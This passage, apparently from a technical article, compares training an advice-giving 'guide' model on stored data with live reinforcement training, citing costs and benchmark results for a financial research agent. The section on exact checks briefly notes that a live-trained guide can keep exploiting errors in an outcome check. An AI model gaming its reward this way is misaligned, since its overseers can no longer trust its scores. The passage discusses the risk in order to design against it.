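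The saving is larger when each run of the task model is slow. Koyluoglu trained a guide for a company's financial research agent, which takes about four minutes and costs about a dollar per question. Running four strategies on each of 1,819 training questions took 7,276 runs, or roughly $7,000. Live training with 20 passes and eight attempts per question would take 40 times as many runs. SFT on the stored results raised the agent's score on a public benchmark from 52.9% to 56.6%, and the cost per question from $0.93 to $1.14. The agent's own high-effort setting reached 56.0% at $1.81. Adding RL didn't improve the results further. This guide writes its advice once, before the agent starts, so the result doesn't show that stored data works equally well over several rounds.

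Live training is also harder to keep stable. Su and colleagues discard badly formatted outputs and groups of attempts whose rewards hardly differ, because training could otherwise break down. With stored data, researchers can repeat a failed training run without calling the task model again. But live training keeps testing the guide on the situations its own messages create, which is the main protection against distribution drift.

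Live training suits tasks with exact checks, such as software with good tests, because a guide in live training can keep exploiting an error in the outcome check. Where a language model has to judge the answer, a stored data set at least lets people review a sample and remove bad examples before training.

Stored guidance is also easier to inspect. Koyluoglu's guide is the easiest to inspect because it selects from four strategies and 103 fixed instructions instead of writing free text. The instructions may not contain names, dates or values from a particular question, which keeps the answer key from leaking into the advice. The fixed format also lets researchers test each part separately. On the financial questions, answers written with the teacher's full advice met 69.3% of the essential requirements, compared with 63.0% without advice and 62.6% when the advice lacked the instructions.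 Researchers can also save and read every message in live training, but the guide has usually learned from a message before anyone reads it.
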